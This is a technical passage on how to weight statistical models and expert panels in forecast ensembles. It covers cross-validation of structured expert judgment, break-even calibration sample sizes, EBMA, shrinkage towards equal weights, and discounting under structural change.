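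Colson and Cooke (2017) address the first of these problems in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which panels of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 calibration questions. For each study, they used some of the questions (the training questions) to set the weights, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. With ten questions, for example, they could train on eight and test on two in 45 ways.

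The table compares performance weights with equal weights by the product of statistical accuracy and information. A ratio above 1 favours performance weights.

| Share of questions used for training | Average ratio | Studies favouring performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 19 of 33 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 22 of 33 |
| 80% | 1.44 | 26 of 33 |
| 90% | 1.53 | 25 of 33 |
| All, scored on the same questions | 3.36 | 32 of 33 |

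Most of the in-sample advantage of performance weights over equal weights disappears out-of-sample. The remaining advantage comes from higher information scores, because performance weights were less statistically accurate than equal weights on the test questions. With 80% of the questions used for training, their statistical accuracy score was about 75% of that for equal weights, but their information score was twice as high.

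More training questions help because weights based on a few answers are very unstable. Colson and Cooke found that this instability fell sharply until about 70% of the questions were in the training set. They recommend 80%, which gives weights close to those the full study would use. However, the remaining 20% is a tiny test set, on which even a poor forecast can look accurate.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 questions. Performance weights did better in 42 of the studies, but their average out-of-sample accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average about 0.5, so the shortfall is modest. Cooke and colleagues consider it worth accepting for narrower forecasts, but it may not be for an analyst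 who mainly needs the 90% intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time.

They also compared the forecasts' medians with the true answers. Averaging the experts' medians, the usual shortcut, gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted distributions. Most of the reduction in errors therefore came from combining whole distributions, and performance weighting reduced them by a further factor of only about 1.13. Even that may overstate the benefit of weighting, because the comparison was in-sample.

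*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) rescored the same 49 studies with five measures of statistical accuracy. Performance weights did better on all but one, a version of the continuous ranked probability score that rewards experts for intervals that are too wide. This answers the complaint that performance weighting does better only when scored by its own formula, but again only in-sample. Weights optimised on one measure also tended to do significantly worse on another, which is a reason to keep several experts in the panel.

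### Does leaving out questions bias the test?

Robert Clemen first asked how the method performs out-of-sample in 2008. He left out one question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. Other researchers later analysed 40 studies and found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of any expert who answered it badly.

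Suppose two experts put the probability of heads at 0.8 and 0.2. After five heads and five tails, weights based on likelihood are equal, and the combined forecast is 0.5. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the removed tail a probability of 0.32. If the analyst removes each toss in turn and forecasts it from the other nine, the likelihood over all ten tosses is about 1% of its value under equal weights.

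The example depends on an exactly even split of heads and tails. With eight heads and two tails, the remaining nine tosses would favour heads, and the omitted toss would usually be heads too. Averaged over all possible sets of ten tosses, leaving one out gives an unbiased estimate of the log score of weights learned from nine. Holding out larger groups doesn't avoid the problem in an even sample, since omitting a group with more tails than heads tilts the weights towards heads.

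A more serious limitation is that cross-validation tests many sets of weights. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 questions, so there were 560 ways to choose 13 questions for training. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these training sets, and for seven of them that weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues accept that the results support the weighting method and not any particular set of weights.

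### Does performance carry over to other questions?

An expert might do well on ten questions by luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the panel's members, 1,000 times per study. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could account for the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

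This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better at stating their uncertainty, at least across questions answered in one session. It doesn't show whether they are better on the questions of interest, which may cover a longer horizon or unfamiliar conditions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, used past changes in food prices to weight experts' forecasts of prices after Brexit. An expert who knows how prices usually move could score well without understanding how a new trade regime would affect them.

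Analysts usually choose calibration questions that resemble the questions of interest. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends questions about future events over questions about past ones, and distinguishes questions from the experts' own field from less closely related ones. Experts can't remember the answers to questions about the near future, but the analyst has to wait for the outcomes before calculating any weights.

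### Questions without a time order

Experts usually answer all the calibration questions at about the same time, so the analyst can't train on early forecasts and test on later ones. Splitting the questions at random does less harm here than it would with a statistical model, because the experts don't learn any answers between questions and there are no parameters that could be fitted to the test outcomes. But a single unexpected event may affect the outcomes of all the questions. If the questions cover ten districts and an epidemic suddenly spreads through all of them, the expert with the highest forecasts will look good on both the training and the test questions.

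The statistical accuracy score assumes that the answers are independent. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimates that 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones in three studies of political violence, terrorism and the oil market. These estimates depend on assumptions about which questions are related. For the 21 questions on political violence, the plausible range is 8 to 15 independent questions.

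An approximate correction replaces *N* in the formula for *T* with the effective number of questions. If the ten districts in the example count as only five independent questions, the accuracy scores of A and B become 0.93 and 0.37, and their weights become 0.43 and 0.45. Expert C's score rises to 0.057, just above the cut-off, and C gets a weight of 0.10. The same answers can therefore produce quite different weights, depending on how closely the analyst thinks the districts are related.

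The correction makes the scores more accurate but doesn't necessarily improve the forecasts. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, some of them deliberately inaccurate, and tested their combined forecasts on new questions with a different common surprise. With the uncorrected scores, optimised weights performed between 1% worse and 6% better than equal weights, and weights without a cut-off performed 16% to 19% better. Correcting for dependence left these results about the same or slightly worse. The simulated experts kept the same strengths and weaknesses on the new questions, which real experts may not do.

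Calleo recommends keeping related questions together when splitting them for cross-validation. If the questions cover several periods, an analyst could hold out one whole period at a time, which would come closer to a test on new conditions. If every question concerns the same week, the analyst cannot learn from any split how the experts would perform in another week.

### Using the weights beside a model's

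These weights divide influence among the experts. An analyst who adds a statistical model can't directly compare the experts' scores with the model's errors from a calibration period, because a statistical accuracy of 0.83 and a squared error of 4 are measured on different scales.

Calculating the model's statistical accuracy from its own calibration period doesn't solve the problem, because the score depends on the number of outcomes. Suppose a model has 200 monthly forecasts, with 20, 80, 80 and 20 outcomes in the four ranges. These are the same proportions as expert A's, but *T* is 20 times as large and the score is 0.0005 instead of 0.83. The longer record gives much stronger evidence that the model's intervals are slightly too narrow. The supplement to the Asian carp study recommends using the smaller *N* for both, which would give the model 0.83 too, but would treat its 200 outcomes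 as if there were only 10. The information scores still couldn't be compared, since they depend on the other forecasts for the same questions.

The model's weight is comparable with the experts' weights if the model answers the same calibration questions, in percentiles and with the same information cut-off. The analyst can then score it as another panel member. Rongen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Colonna and colleagues that treated COVID-19 models as experts in this way. The model must not have been fitted to the answers, which often rules out questions about the past unless the analyst refits the model to earlier data.

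If the statistical model can't produce forecasts for the calibration questions, the experts' scores on them can only help weight the experts against each other. The analyst can use these scores to combine the experts into one component, preferably without optimisation, so that the result doesn't depend on a single person. The analyst has to base the panel's weight relative to the model on forecasts that both made of the same outcomes. Until there are enough of these, the analyst has to fix that weight in advance and record the panel's forecasts from the first round onwards.

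## How much calibration data the weights need

Ten past forecasts from a model and ten from an expert panel are enough to calculate weights, but often too few for those weights to improve on equal weights. Estimated weights contain chance error, which shrinks as the calibration period gets longer. Equal weights avoid this error but don't reflect real differences in accuracy. For two unbiased forecasts, a short derivation gives the number of past cases at which these two disadvantages are equally large.

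### The break-even number

Suppose the errors of the two forecasts, *e*₁ and *e*₂, have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation of ρ, and the first forecast has weight *w*. The ensemble's expected squared error reaches its minimum, *V*, at the weight *w*\* from the Bates and Granger formula. At any other weight it is

$$MSE(w) = V + (w-w^*)^2 D, \qquad D = \sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

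*D* is the variance of the difference between the two errors. If the forecasts are nearly always the same, *D* is close to zero and the choice of weight hardly matters.

Equal weights therefore add (0.5 − *w*\*)²*D* to the minimum. To find what estimated weights add, note that the ensemble's error equals *e*₂ − *w*(*e*₂ − *e*₁), so the analyst can estimate *w*\* by regressing *e*₂ on *e*₂ − *e*₁. The residuals of this regression have variance *V*, and with *n* independent cases the estimated weight has a variance of about *V*/(*nD*). On average, estimated weights therefore add

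$$D \times \frac{V}{nD} = \frac{V}{n}.$$

*D* cancels out because a weight is hard to estimate when the forecasts are similar, but an error in it then does little harm. Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even number of cases:

$$n_0 = \frac{V}{(0.5-w^*)^2D} = \frac{4\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)^2}.$$

The table works through two pairs of forecasts with uncorrelated errors.

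| | Variances 4 and 2 | Variances 2.2 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the first forecast | 0.333 | 0.476 |
| Lowest possible squared error, *V* | 1.333 | 1.048 |
| Variance of the difference, *D* | 6 | 4.2 |
| Added by equal weights | 0.167 | 0.0024 |
| Added by weights from 20 cases | 0.067 | 0.052 |
| Break-even number of cases | 8 | 440 |

In the earlier example, the model had an error variance of 4 and the expert had an error variance of 2. Out-of-sample weights gave that ensemble a squared error of 1.33, which assumes that the analyst knew both variances exactly. If the analyst estimated them from 20 cases, the average squared error would be 1.40, still better than the 1.50 from equal weights. With four cases it would be 1.67, worse than equal weights.

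For the closely matched pair, 440 monthly cases would take almost 37 years to collect. The analyst loses almost nothing without them, since equal weights are only 0.2% worse than the best weights, while weights estimated from 20 cases would be 5% worse.

These figures slightly understate how much data estimated weights need. If the errors are normally distributed, the average loss from estimating the weights is exactly *V*/(*n* − 2), which raises the break-even numbers to 10 and 442.

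### Dependent errors

The correlation between the two components' errors can raise or lower the break-even number. The next table holds the measured accuracy of the forecasts constant and changes only the correlation.

| Squared error of the worse forecast relative to the better | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.5 times | 24 | 18 | 9 |
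| 1.25 times | 80 | 60 | 29 |
| 1.1 times | 440 | 330 | 158 |

For a given difference in accuracy, fewer cases are needed when the correlation is higher, because averaging in the worse forecast then cancels less of the better one's error. The number in the top right corner has little practical use, since the best weight there is −0.18 and a negative weight estimated from three cases is unreliable.

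In practice, though, errors are often correlated because both components missed the same event, and such events also make the two forecasts more alike in accuracy. Suppose a shared surprise with a variance of 4 is added to both errors in the first example. The variances become 8 and 6. The best weight, *D* and the extra error from equal weights don't change, but *V* rises to 5.33 and the break-even number rises from 8 to 32. A model and an expert whose errors come mainly from shared surprises therefore need a long common record, even if one is clearly better at predicting whatever is predictable.

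Dependence between successive errors also raises the number of calibration forecasts needed. In the 80-quarter calendar, each forecast covers four quarters and shares three of them with the next one. If both components' errors build up from independent quarterly shocks, the variance of the estimated weight is 2.75 times as large as it would be with independent forecasts. The 20 calibration forecasts are then equivalent to about seven independent ones, and the break-even number for variances of 4 and 2 rises from 8 to 22. Twenty forecasts would therefore be slightly too few to justify estimated weights, even though one component's squared error is twice the other's.

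### More than two components

With *K* components whose weights sum to one, the analyst has to estimate *K* − 1 weights. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, put the expected cost at (*K* − 1)/*n* of the lowest possible squared error. If equal weights are worse than the best weights by a proportion *g*, the break-even number is

$$n_0 = \frac{K-1}{g}.$$

For example, if the best weights would outperform equal weights by 5%, an ensemble needs 20 calibration cases for two components, 80 for five, and 380 for 20. A regression that also estimates a constant needs more cases because it has one more coefficient. EBMA for yes-or-no events estimates two correction coefficients per component as well as the weights, so it estimates eight numbers for three components.

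Elliott and Liao then asked how large *g* is likely to be. They compared pairs of economists who had both forecast US economic growth for at least 40 of the same quarters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2019. The two economists in most pairs were about equally accurate, and the errors were positively correlated in every pair, even after the researchers tried to remove the part that nobody could have forecast.

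The researchers next drew random sets of correlations with these features, assuming equal accuracy and no negative weights. For the great majority of these sets, equal weights were less than 5% worse than the best weights. With seven forecasters, nearly all the possible gains over equal weights were smaller than the accuracy lost by estimating the weights from 100 cases, and 90% were still smaller with 200 cases. These results depend on the assumption of equal accuracy, which is reasonable for professional economists but may not be for a model and an expert panel that use different information.

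### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Simple averages of forecasts often outperform combinations that use estimated "optimal" weights, a finding economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes it to the error in weights estimated from limited data.

*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) derives this result more generally. The usual proof that optimal weights can't do worse than equal weights treats the weights as fixed, but they are estimates that would differ in another sample. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts it combines, the ensemble's variance increases by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts, which is the *V*/*n* above. If it isn't independent, the ensemble can also be biased, even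 when both components are unbiased.

They measured the effect by simulating a series in which each value depends on the previous two. One component forecasts the next value from the latest value, and the other from the value before that. In each of a million repetitions, they used the true parameters for both components and estimated only the weight, from 30 observations.

When the two components were equally accurate, the ensemble's error variance was 3% to 4% larger with estimated optimal weights than with equal weights. The *V*/*n* formula predicts 3.6%, because 30 observations give 28 pairs of errors. When the components differed most in accuracy, the estimated weights reduced the variance by 16%.

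Weights that ignored the correlation between the errors did nearly as well in the second situation, with a reduction of 14%, and were never more than about 1% worse than equal weights in the first. Smith and Wallis also support ignoring correlations, because the resulting inverse-error weights are much more stable than regression weights. For two equally accurate forecasts, the variance of an inverse-error weight is about (1 − ρ)² times that of a regression weight. With a correlation of 0.8 and 20 cases, its standard error is 0.07, compared with 0.34 for the regression weight. But inverse-error weights approach the wrong value as data accumulate, so they suit short records better than long ones.

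Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, combined forecasts of gross national product from four large econometric models. The simple average and a method that assumed independent errors both did well. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tried several kinds of weights on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Only a few beat the simple average for economic growth and unemployment. The results for inflation were better, but became less convincing once the researchers allowed for the number of methods they had tried.

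In the US survey, Elliott and Liao formed 6,648 groups of three economists with more than 40 forecast quarters in common. Estimated weights necessarily did better in-sample, but the simple average did better out-of-sample in about half of the groups. With 40 cases, estimating two free weights increases forecast error by about 5%, so an even split is roughly what one would expect if the best weights typically reduced error by a similar amount. However, many of the groups share members, so they provide far less evidence than 6,648 independent groups would.

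*The PollyVote Forecast for the 2016 American Presidential Election* (2016) states that the simple average generally wins when there are many forecasts and the best weights are close to equal. The formula leads to the same conclusion, since more components increase *K* − 1 and nearly equal best weights reduce *g*.

Adding more forecasters also stops helping much fairly soon. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, found that averages of 5 to 10 representative US forecasters achieve most of the possible gain in accuracy. A model in which all forecasters are equally accurate and equally correlated, so that equal weights are optimal, reproduces their results almost perfectly. This match is weaker support for equal weights than it seems, because they prove that the model will match the average performance of groups of each size under very weak conditions.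 The match therefore doesn't show that the individual forecasters are interchangeable.

### The dispute over EBMA

Montgomery and colleagues' presidential election study became a test case for these arguments. They tested EBMA out of sample on the nine elections from 1976 to 2008, using overlapping training and calibration data. Its root mean squared error was 1.72 percentage points, compared with 2.27 for each of the two best components. Its stated uncertainty was about right, since eight of the nine results fell within its 90% intervals.

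The six models' weights were based on only six elections for 1976 and 14 for 2008. If estimating EBMA's weights added as much error as estimating regression weights, equal weights would have to be at least 36% worse than the best ones to justify estimating five free weights from 14 elections. EBMA's weights can't be negative, which makes them more stable than regression weights, but they still changed a lot between 2004 and 2008, even though only one election had been added. The table shows the weights and the forecast errors in percentage points. The simple average in the last row is calculated from the six component errors.

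| Forecast | Weight for 2004 | Error in 2004 | Weight for 2008 | Error in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 6.33 |
| Abramowitz | 0.00 | 2.20 | 0.06 | −2.37 |
| Hibbs | 0.12 | 1.54 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Fair | 0.48 | 4.82 | 0.00 | −2.02 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | 0.00 | −0.41 | 0.17 | −2.64 |
| Erikson and Wlezien | 0.00 | 4.76 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| EBMA ensemble | – | 2.08 | – | −0.53 |
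| Simple average | – | 2.24 | – | −0.37 |

Fair's model went from the largest weight to none after one bad forecast. The simple average was slightly worse than EBMA in 2004 and slightly better in 2008, so the weights made little difference in these two elections.

The EBMA errors in the table also differ from the weighted averages of the component errors, which are about 2.7 and 1.3. The published forecasts may be medians of the EBMA distribution. A median would be less affected by Campbell's large miss in 2008, when his model used a poll taken soon after an unusually late Republican convention. Some of EBMA's accuracy may therefore have come from limiting the influence of an outlier, which an analyst can do without estimating weights.

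Montgomery and colleagues did not report a simple average for the elections. Graefe, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2015) reanalysed and extended the election study in *Limitations of Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging for forecasting social science problems*, and found that EBMA's error was 33% higher than the simple average's. They also reviewed five earlier studies of economic forecasts. The simple average was more accurate in four of them, and EBMA's error was 5% higher on average. They advise forecasters to use simple averages unless there is strong evidence for unequal weights.

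In the same journal issue, Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2015), in *Calibrating ensemble forecasting models with sparse data in the social sciences*, accepted part of this criticism. They write that EBMA works well with many calibration outcomes, few components and few missing forecasts, but that social science data often don't meet these conditions, and EBMA may then give components the wrong weights. Their solution is a "wisdom of the crowds" parameter that guarantees every component a minimum weight. If the minimum is *m*, each round of the estimation sets

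$$w_k = m + (1-Km)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\hat z_{kt},$$

where *ẑ*ₖₜ is component *k*'s share of the credit for outcome *t*, as before. A minimum of zero gives ordinary EBMA, and a minimum of 1/*K* gives equal weights.

The minimum also changes weights that are well above it. In the four-month insurgency example, the model's EBMA weight settled at 0.31 and the expert's at 0.69. With a minimum of 0.1, the model's weight settles at about 0.42. Applying the formula once to the final weights would give only 0.35, but the algorithm applies it in every round, and a higher weight in one round increases the model's share of the credit in the next.

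Montgomery and colleagues report that the new parameter improved EBMA's forecasts of the 2012 presidential election and of the US unemployment rate. One election is very little evidence, and beating ordinary EBMA is easier than beating the simple average. The analyst also has to choose the minimum. It defaults to zero in Montgomery and colleagues' software, according to the documentation in *R/calibrateEnsemble.R*, so keeping the default gives the original method.

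The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. The election data had far fewer observations than any plausible break-even number for six components. The insurgency study had 696 observations and three components of very unequal quality, and EBMA beat the simple average there. Hegre and colleagues later found a similar split, with EBMA helping for countries but not for small grid cells.

### Shrinking towards equal weights

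An analyst doesn't have to choose between estimated and equal weights. Shrinkage moves each estimated weight part of the way towards 1/*K*:

$$w_k = \frac{\lambda}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat w_k.$$

For two components, this adds (1 − λ)²*V*/*n* for estimation error and λ²(0.5 − *w*\*)²*D* for the remaining distance from the best weights. The sum is lowest when

$$\lambda = \frac{n_0}{n_0+n}.$$

The analyst should therefore shrink the weights halfway when the number of cases equals the break-even number, and less as the data accumulate. For the model and expert with variances of 4 and 2, λ would be 0.5 with eight cases and 0.29 with 20. For the closely matched pair, λ would still be 0.96 with 20 cases.

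| Added to the lowest squared error, variances 4 and 2 | 5 cases | 8 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| Equal weights | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Halfway between them | 0.108 | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| Best shrinkage | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.023 |

Nobody knows the exact break-even number in advance, but a rough guess is enough. Shrinking the estimated weights halfway towards equal weights beats using either set alone whenever the number of cases is between a third of the break-even number and three times it. In this example, that range is 3 to 24 cases, about the length of many expert records.

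Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, estimate λ from the data. They calculate optimal weights on one period and use a second period to decide how far to shrink them. Their formula amounts to treating the optimally weighted and equally weighted ensembles as two forecasts and finding the best combination of them:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_t e_{O,t}\,(e_{O,t}-e_{E,t})}{\sum_t (e_{O,t}-e_{E,t})^2},$$

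where *e*ₒ and *e*ᴇ are the errors of the two ensembles in the second period. They set λ to 0 if the result is negative and to 1 if it is greater than 1. The second period has to provide only one number, however many components there are, but it uses up outcomes that could have helped to estimate the weights.

Feng and colleagues forecast US stock returns in excess of the Treasury bill rate, using 13 predictors and data from 1996 to 2019. One month ahead, their method beat the historical average return for every split of the data they tried, while equal and optimal weights did worse than that average. λ was usually close to 1 at this horizon but lower at 12 and 24 months, where versions of the optimal weights did best. The one-month gains shrank when the researchers extended the data to December 2024.

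The paper also gives an exact condition for equal weights to be optimal. The variance of a component's errors, plus their covariances with every other component's errors, must add up to the same total for each component. A component can therefore be less accurate than the others and still receive an equal weight if its errors are less correlated with theirs. With two components, the condition means that both are equally accurate. Feng and colleagues say that earlier research had missed this condition, but Elliott and Liao cite it from a 2016 book by Elliott and Timmermann.

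Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink towards weights based on past performance instead. In the simplest version of their method, the weights minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^2\,(f_k-\bar f)^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k-s_k)^2,$$

where *f*ₖ is component *k*'s current forecast, *f̄* is the centre of the current forecasts and *s*ₖ is the weight suggested by its record. The first term reduces the weight of forecasts far from the centre. The components don't need to have forecast the same past outcomes, so the method can handle experts who join and leave. It beat the alternatives that Su and colleagues tested on Walmart's product sales and on the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

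This method is less suitable for an ensemble of one model and one expert panel. Two forecasts are always equally far from their average, so the first term can't identify an outlier. It only pulls the weights towards equality, and does so more strongly when the two disagree. An expert panel may disagree with a model because the experts know something that isn't in the model's data, and then the panel should get more weight. Su and colleagues acknowledge that unusual forecasts can contain private information, and rely on the past record to offset this problem.

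A simpler option is to drop some components and average the rest. Elliott and Liao show that if the components are equally accurate and neither correlations nor weights can be negative, the simple average does worst when the best weights are zero for some components and equal for the others. They propose choosing the subset whose average had the smallest past error. The table shows squared errors from their simulations with eight forecasts and 100 calibration cases.

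| Forecasts that deserve weight | Best possible | Estimated weights | Simple average | Shrinkage | Chosen subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 1.500 | 1.614 | 1.735 | 1.702 | 1.530 |
| 5 of 8 | 1.200 | 1.293 | 1.304 | 1.289 | 1.263 |
| 7 of 8 | 1.143 | 1.230 | 1.156 | 1.155 | 1.214 |

Choosing a subset helps a lot when most of the forecasts are nearly copies of one another, as several versions of one model might be. When nearly all the forecasts deserve weight, choosing a subset does 5% worse than the simple average because it sometimes drops the wrong ones. The simulations also favour this method, since the best weights in all three rows are those of a subset average.

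### Pooling across series

Analysts can also get more cases by using one set of weights for many series. Montgomery and colleagues did this in the insurgency study and got 696 observations from 24 months of calibration data.

If errors in the same month have a correlation of 0.3 between any two countries, those 696 observations carry about as much information about the weights as 198 independent ones. Insurgencies also tend to continue from month to month, which lowers the effective number further. Only about 57 of the observations were months with an insurgency.

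The Supreme Court data raise the same problem. If the algorithm's and the experts' Brier scores of 0.29 and 0.23 were the squared errors of two unbiased, uncorrelated forecasts, the break-even number would be about 74. There are far more calibration votes than this (395), but they come from only about 44 cases, and the justices' votes in a case are far from independent. Whether the data were enough depends on how much information each additional vote in the same case adds.

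Pooling assumes that the best weights are similar for every series. An expert panel might know one country well and another hardly at all, and common weights would then be wrong for both. With many series, pooled weights are still better than separate ones if the best weights vary less between series than the chance error in estimating them from a single series. With error variances of 4 and 2, and 20 cases per series, a weight estimated from one series has a standard error of about 0.11, so pooling is better if the best weights typically lie within about 0.1 of their average.

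An analyst who isn't sure whether to pool the series can shrink each one's weights towards the pooled weights instead of towards equal weights. This helps most with experts, who may have made few forecasts on each question but a reasonable number across all questions.

### Testing whether the data justify unequal weights

An analyst can't tell whether the calibration period is long enough just by putting the observed errors into the break-even formula. Even when two forecasts are equally accurate, chance makes their observed errors differ, which gives unequal weights an apparent advantage of *V*/*n* on average. With 20 cases, the formula would typically give a break-even number of around 20 even if the true number were infinite.

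A simple check is to divide the distance between the estimated weight and 0.5 by the weight's standard error. This ratio is typically about √(*n*/*n*₀), so it is around 1 at the break-even number, *n*₀. To have an even chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, the analyst needs almost four times the break-even number, or about 31 cases for variances of 4 and 2. With between 8 and 31 cases, an analyst who relies on this test will therefore usually choose equal weights, even though estimated weights would be better on average.

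Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, developed a more general test that works for any number of forecasters and any method of weighting. The null hypothesis is that the simple average is more accurate than the proposed weights. Many combinations of biases, variances and correlations would make this true, so the test finds the one that best fits the observed forecasts. It then calculates how surprising the data would be if that combination were correct, and the analyst can reject the simple average if the result is surprising enough.

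The usual alternative is to compare the proposed weights with equal weights by cross-validation. In simulations where the better method was known, Huang and colleagues found that cross-validation worked well but made more mistakes than their test when samples were small. The gap was largest when the proposed weights were far from equal. The small-sample result is plausible because, with 12 cases, cross-validation has to learn the weights from even fewer cases and compare the two methods on a handful of noisy errors, while the test uses all the cases at once.

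The researchers who designed the test also made the comparison, using simulated forecasters whose accuracy and correlations didn't change. The test assumes this stability, so it can't allow for real forecasters getting better or worse. The researchers also suggest using the test before collecting any data, to estimate how many forecasts each expert would need to make. That may be its most valuable use for a mixed ensemble, because nobody can collect expert forecasts after the fact.

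Any such test has a yes-or-no result, so one additional case can switch the ensemble from equal weights to very unequal ones. Shrinking the weights towards equality avoids this jump. For a model and a single expert panel with 10 to 30 common forecasts, weights halfway between equal and inverse-error weights are a reasonable default. The analyst can use the test to decide whether to move closer to the inverse-error weights. With more than two components and the same amount of data, equal weights are usually safer, unless some components are clearly poor enough to drop.

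## Old data or recent data when conditions change

The break-even numbers depend on the components' relative accuracy staying the same. If it changes, old cases pull the weights towards values that suited an earlier period. A shorter calibration window lets the weights follow changes in accuracy, but it leaves fewer cases to learn from and so increases the chance error in the weights.

### A sliding window for the weather

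Raftery and colleagues re-estimated their weights for each day's temperature forecast, using only the most recent weeks of data. They compared windows of 10 to 60 days and scored all of them on the same days. Errors fell substantially as the window grew to 25 days and hardly changed after that. The 90% intervals contained 90% of outcomes at 25 days but were too narrow with shorter windows. They chose 25 days for temperature, found the same length best for air pressure, and wrote that there is no automatic way to choose the length. The temperature weights changed little during the study, so the study is weak evidence that adjusting weights to follow changes in accuracy improved the forecasts.

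A short window works here because outcomes arrive daily from many weather stations, two days after the forecasts. A quarterly economic series takes more than six years to provide 25 outcomes, and US presidential elections take a century to provide as many. Adding other countries helps less than adding weather stations, because a recession often hits all the countries at once. Economic forecasts also tend to have long horizons, so it takes longer to learn their errors.

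### A break in a small ensemble

The relative accuracy of experts and models changes over time. Ganics and Odendahl (2021), in *Bayesian VAR forecasts, survey information and structural change in the euro area*, combined a statistical model with the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They found that the survey's growth forecasts were more accurate than the model's around two recessions and during the slow recovery that followed. Candelon and Roccazzella (2025), in *Evaluating Inflation Forecasts in the Euro Area*, calculated in hindsight the best weights for several institutions' forecasts. They found that the central bank's own forecasts were the most informative from 2009 to 2021, but that this changed in 2022.

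Suppose a model has a squared error of 2 for 24 quarters, then 8 after conditions change. An expert panel has a squared error of 4 throughout, and its errors are uncorrelated with the model's. The best weight on the model falls from 0.67 to 0.33 when conditions change. An analyst combines the two forecasts using inverse-error weights and learns each outcome at the end of its quarter.

Besides an expanding or a rolling window, the analyst can use exponential discounting, which keeps every past quarter but reduces its influence as it ages:

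$$MSE_{k,t} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-i}\,e_{ki}^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-i}}.$$

Here *e*ₖᵢ is component *k*'s error in quarter *i*, and λ is a number below 1. If λ is 0.9, each quarter counts 10% less than the one after it. Over a long record, the result is about as steady as an average of 19 equally weighted quarters.

Four quarters after the break, the model's average squared error in the expanding window is (24 × 2 + 4 × 8)/28 ≈ 2.86, so its weight is 4/(2.86 + 4) ≈ 0.58. The table gives the model's weight under each method, ignoring chance error.

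| Quarters since the break | Expanding window | Rolling window of 8 quarters | Discounting, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 24 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

With the old weight of 0.67, the ensemble's squared error after the break is 4.0, no better than the panel's alone. Equal weights would give 3.0 and the best weights 2.67. The expanding window takes three years just to get back to equal weights.

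The rolling window looks much better in the table than it would in practice, because estimates from eight quarters contain a lot of chance error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the rolling window's average squared error before the break is about 1.48. Using all 24 quarters would give 1.38, and equal weights 1.50. Eight quarters after the break, when the rolling window contains only new data, its average squared error is about 2.96, compared with 3.00 for equal weights, so the analyst gains almost nothing by following the change.

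Averaging the rolling weights with equal weights gives smaller squared errors on both occasions, about 1.42 and 2.84. When expert records are short and conditions are unsettled, this is a better default than a short window alone or the full record.

A longer horizon makes every method slower to adapt to a break. If forecasts are made four quarters ahead, the first four outcomes after the break were all forecast before it. During that year, the weights shift toward whichever component happened to be less wrong about the break, which may not be the one that forecasts better under the new conditions.

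### Discounting in the British pandemic response

Silk, Bowman and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, used discounting to combine nine epidemic models that were informing the UK government. They weighted the models by the inverse of their scores over the previous 20 days, with a daily λ of 0.9, so a day's score counted about half as much after a week. To score each model, they used its latest forecasts made without data from those 20 days. The table shows median interval scores over the next 14 days, where lower is better.

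| Weights | Daily deaths | Hospital beds | Intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted inverse scores | 2.16 | 24.5 | 3.80 |
| Equal | 2.25 | 27.6 | 4.07 |

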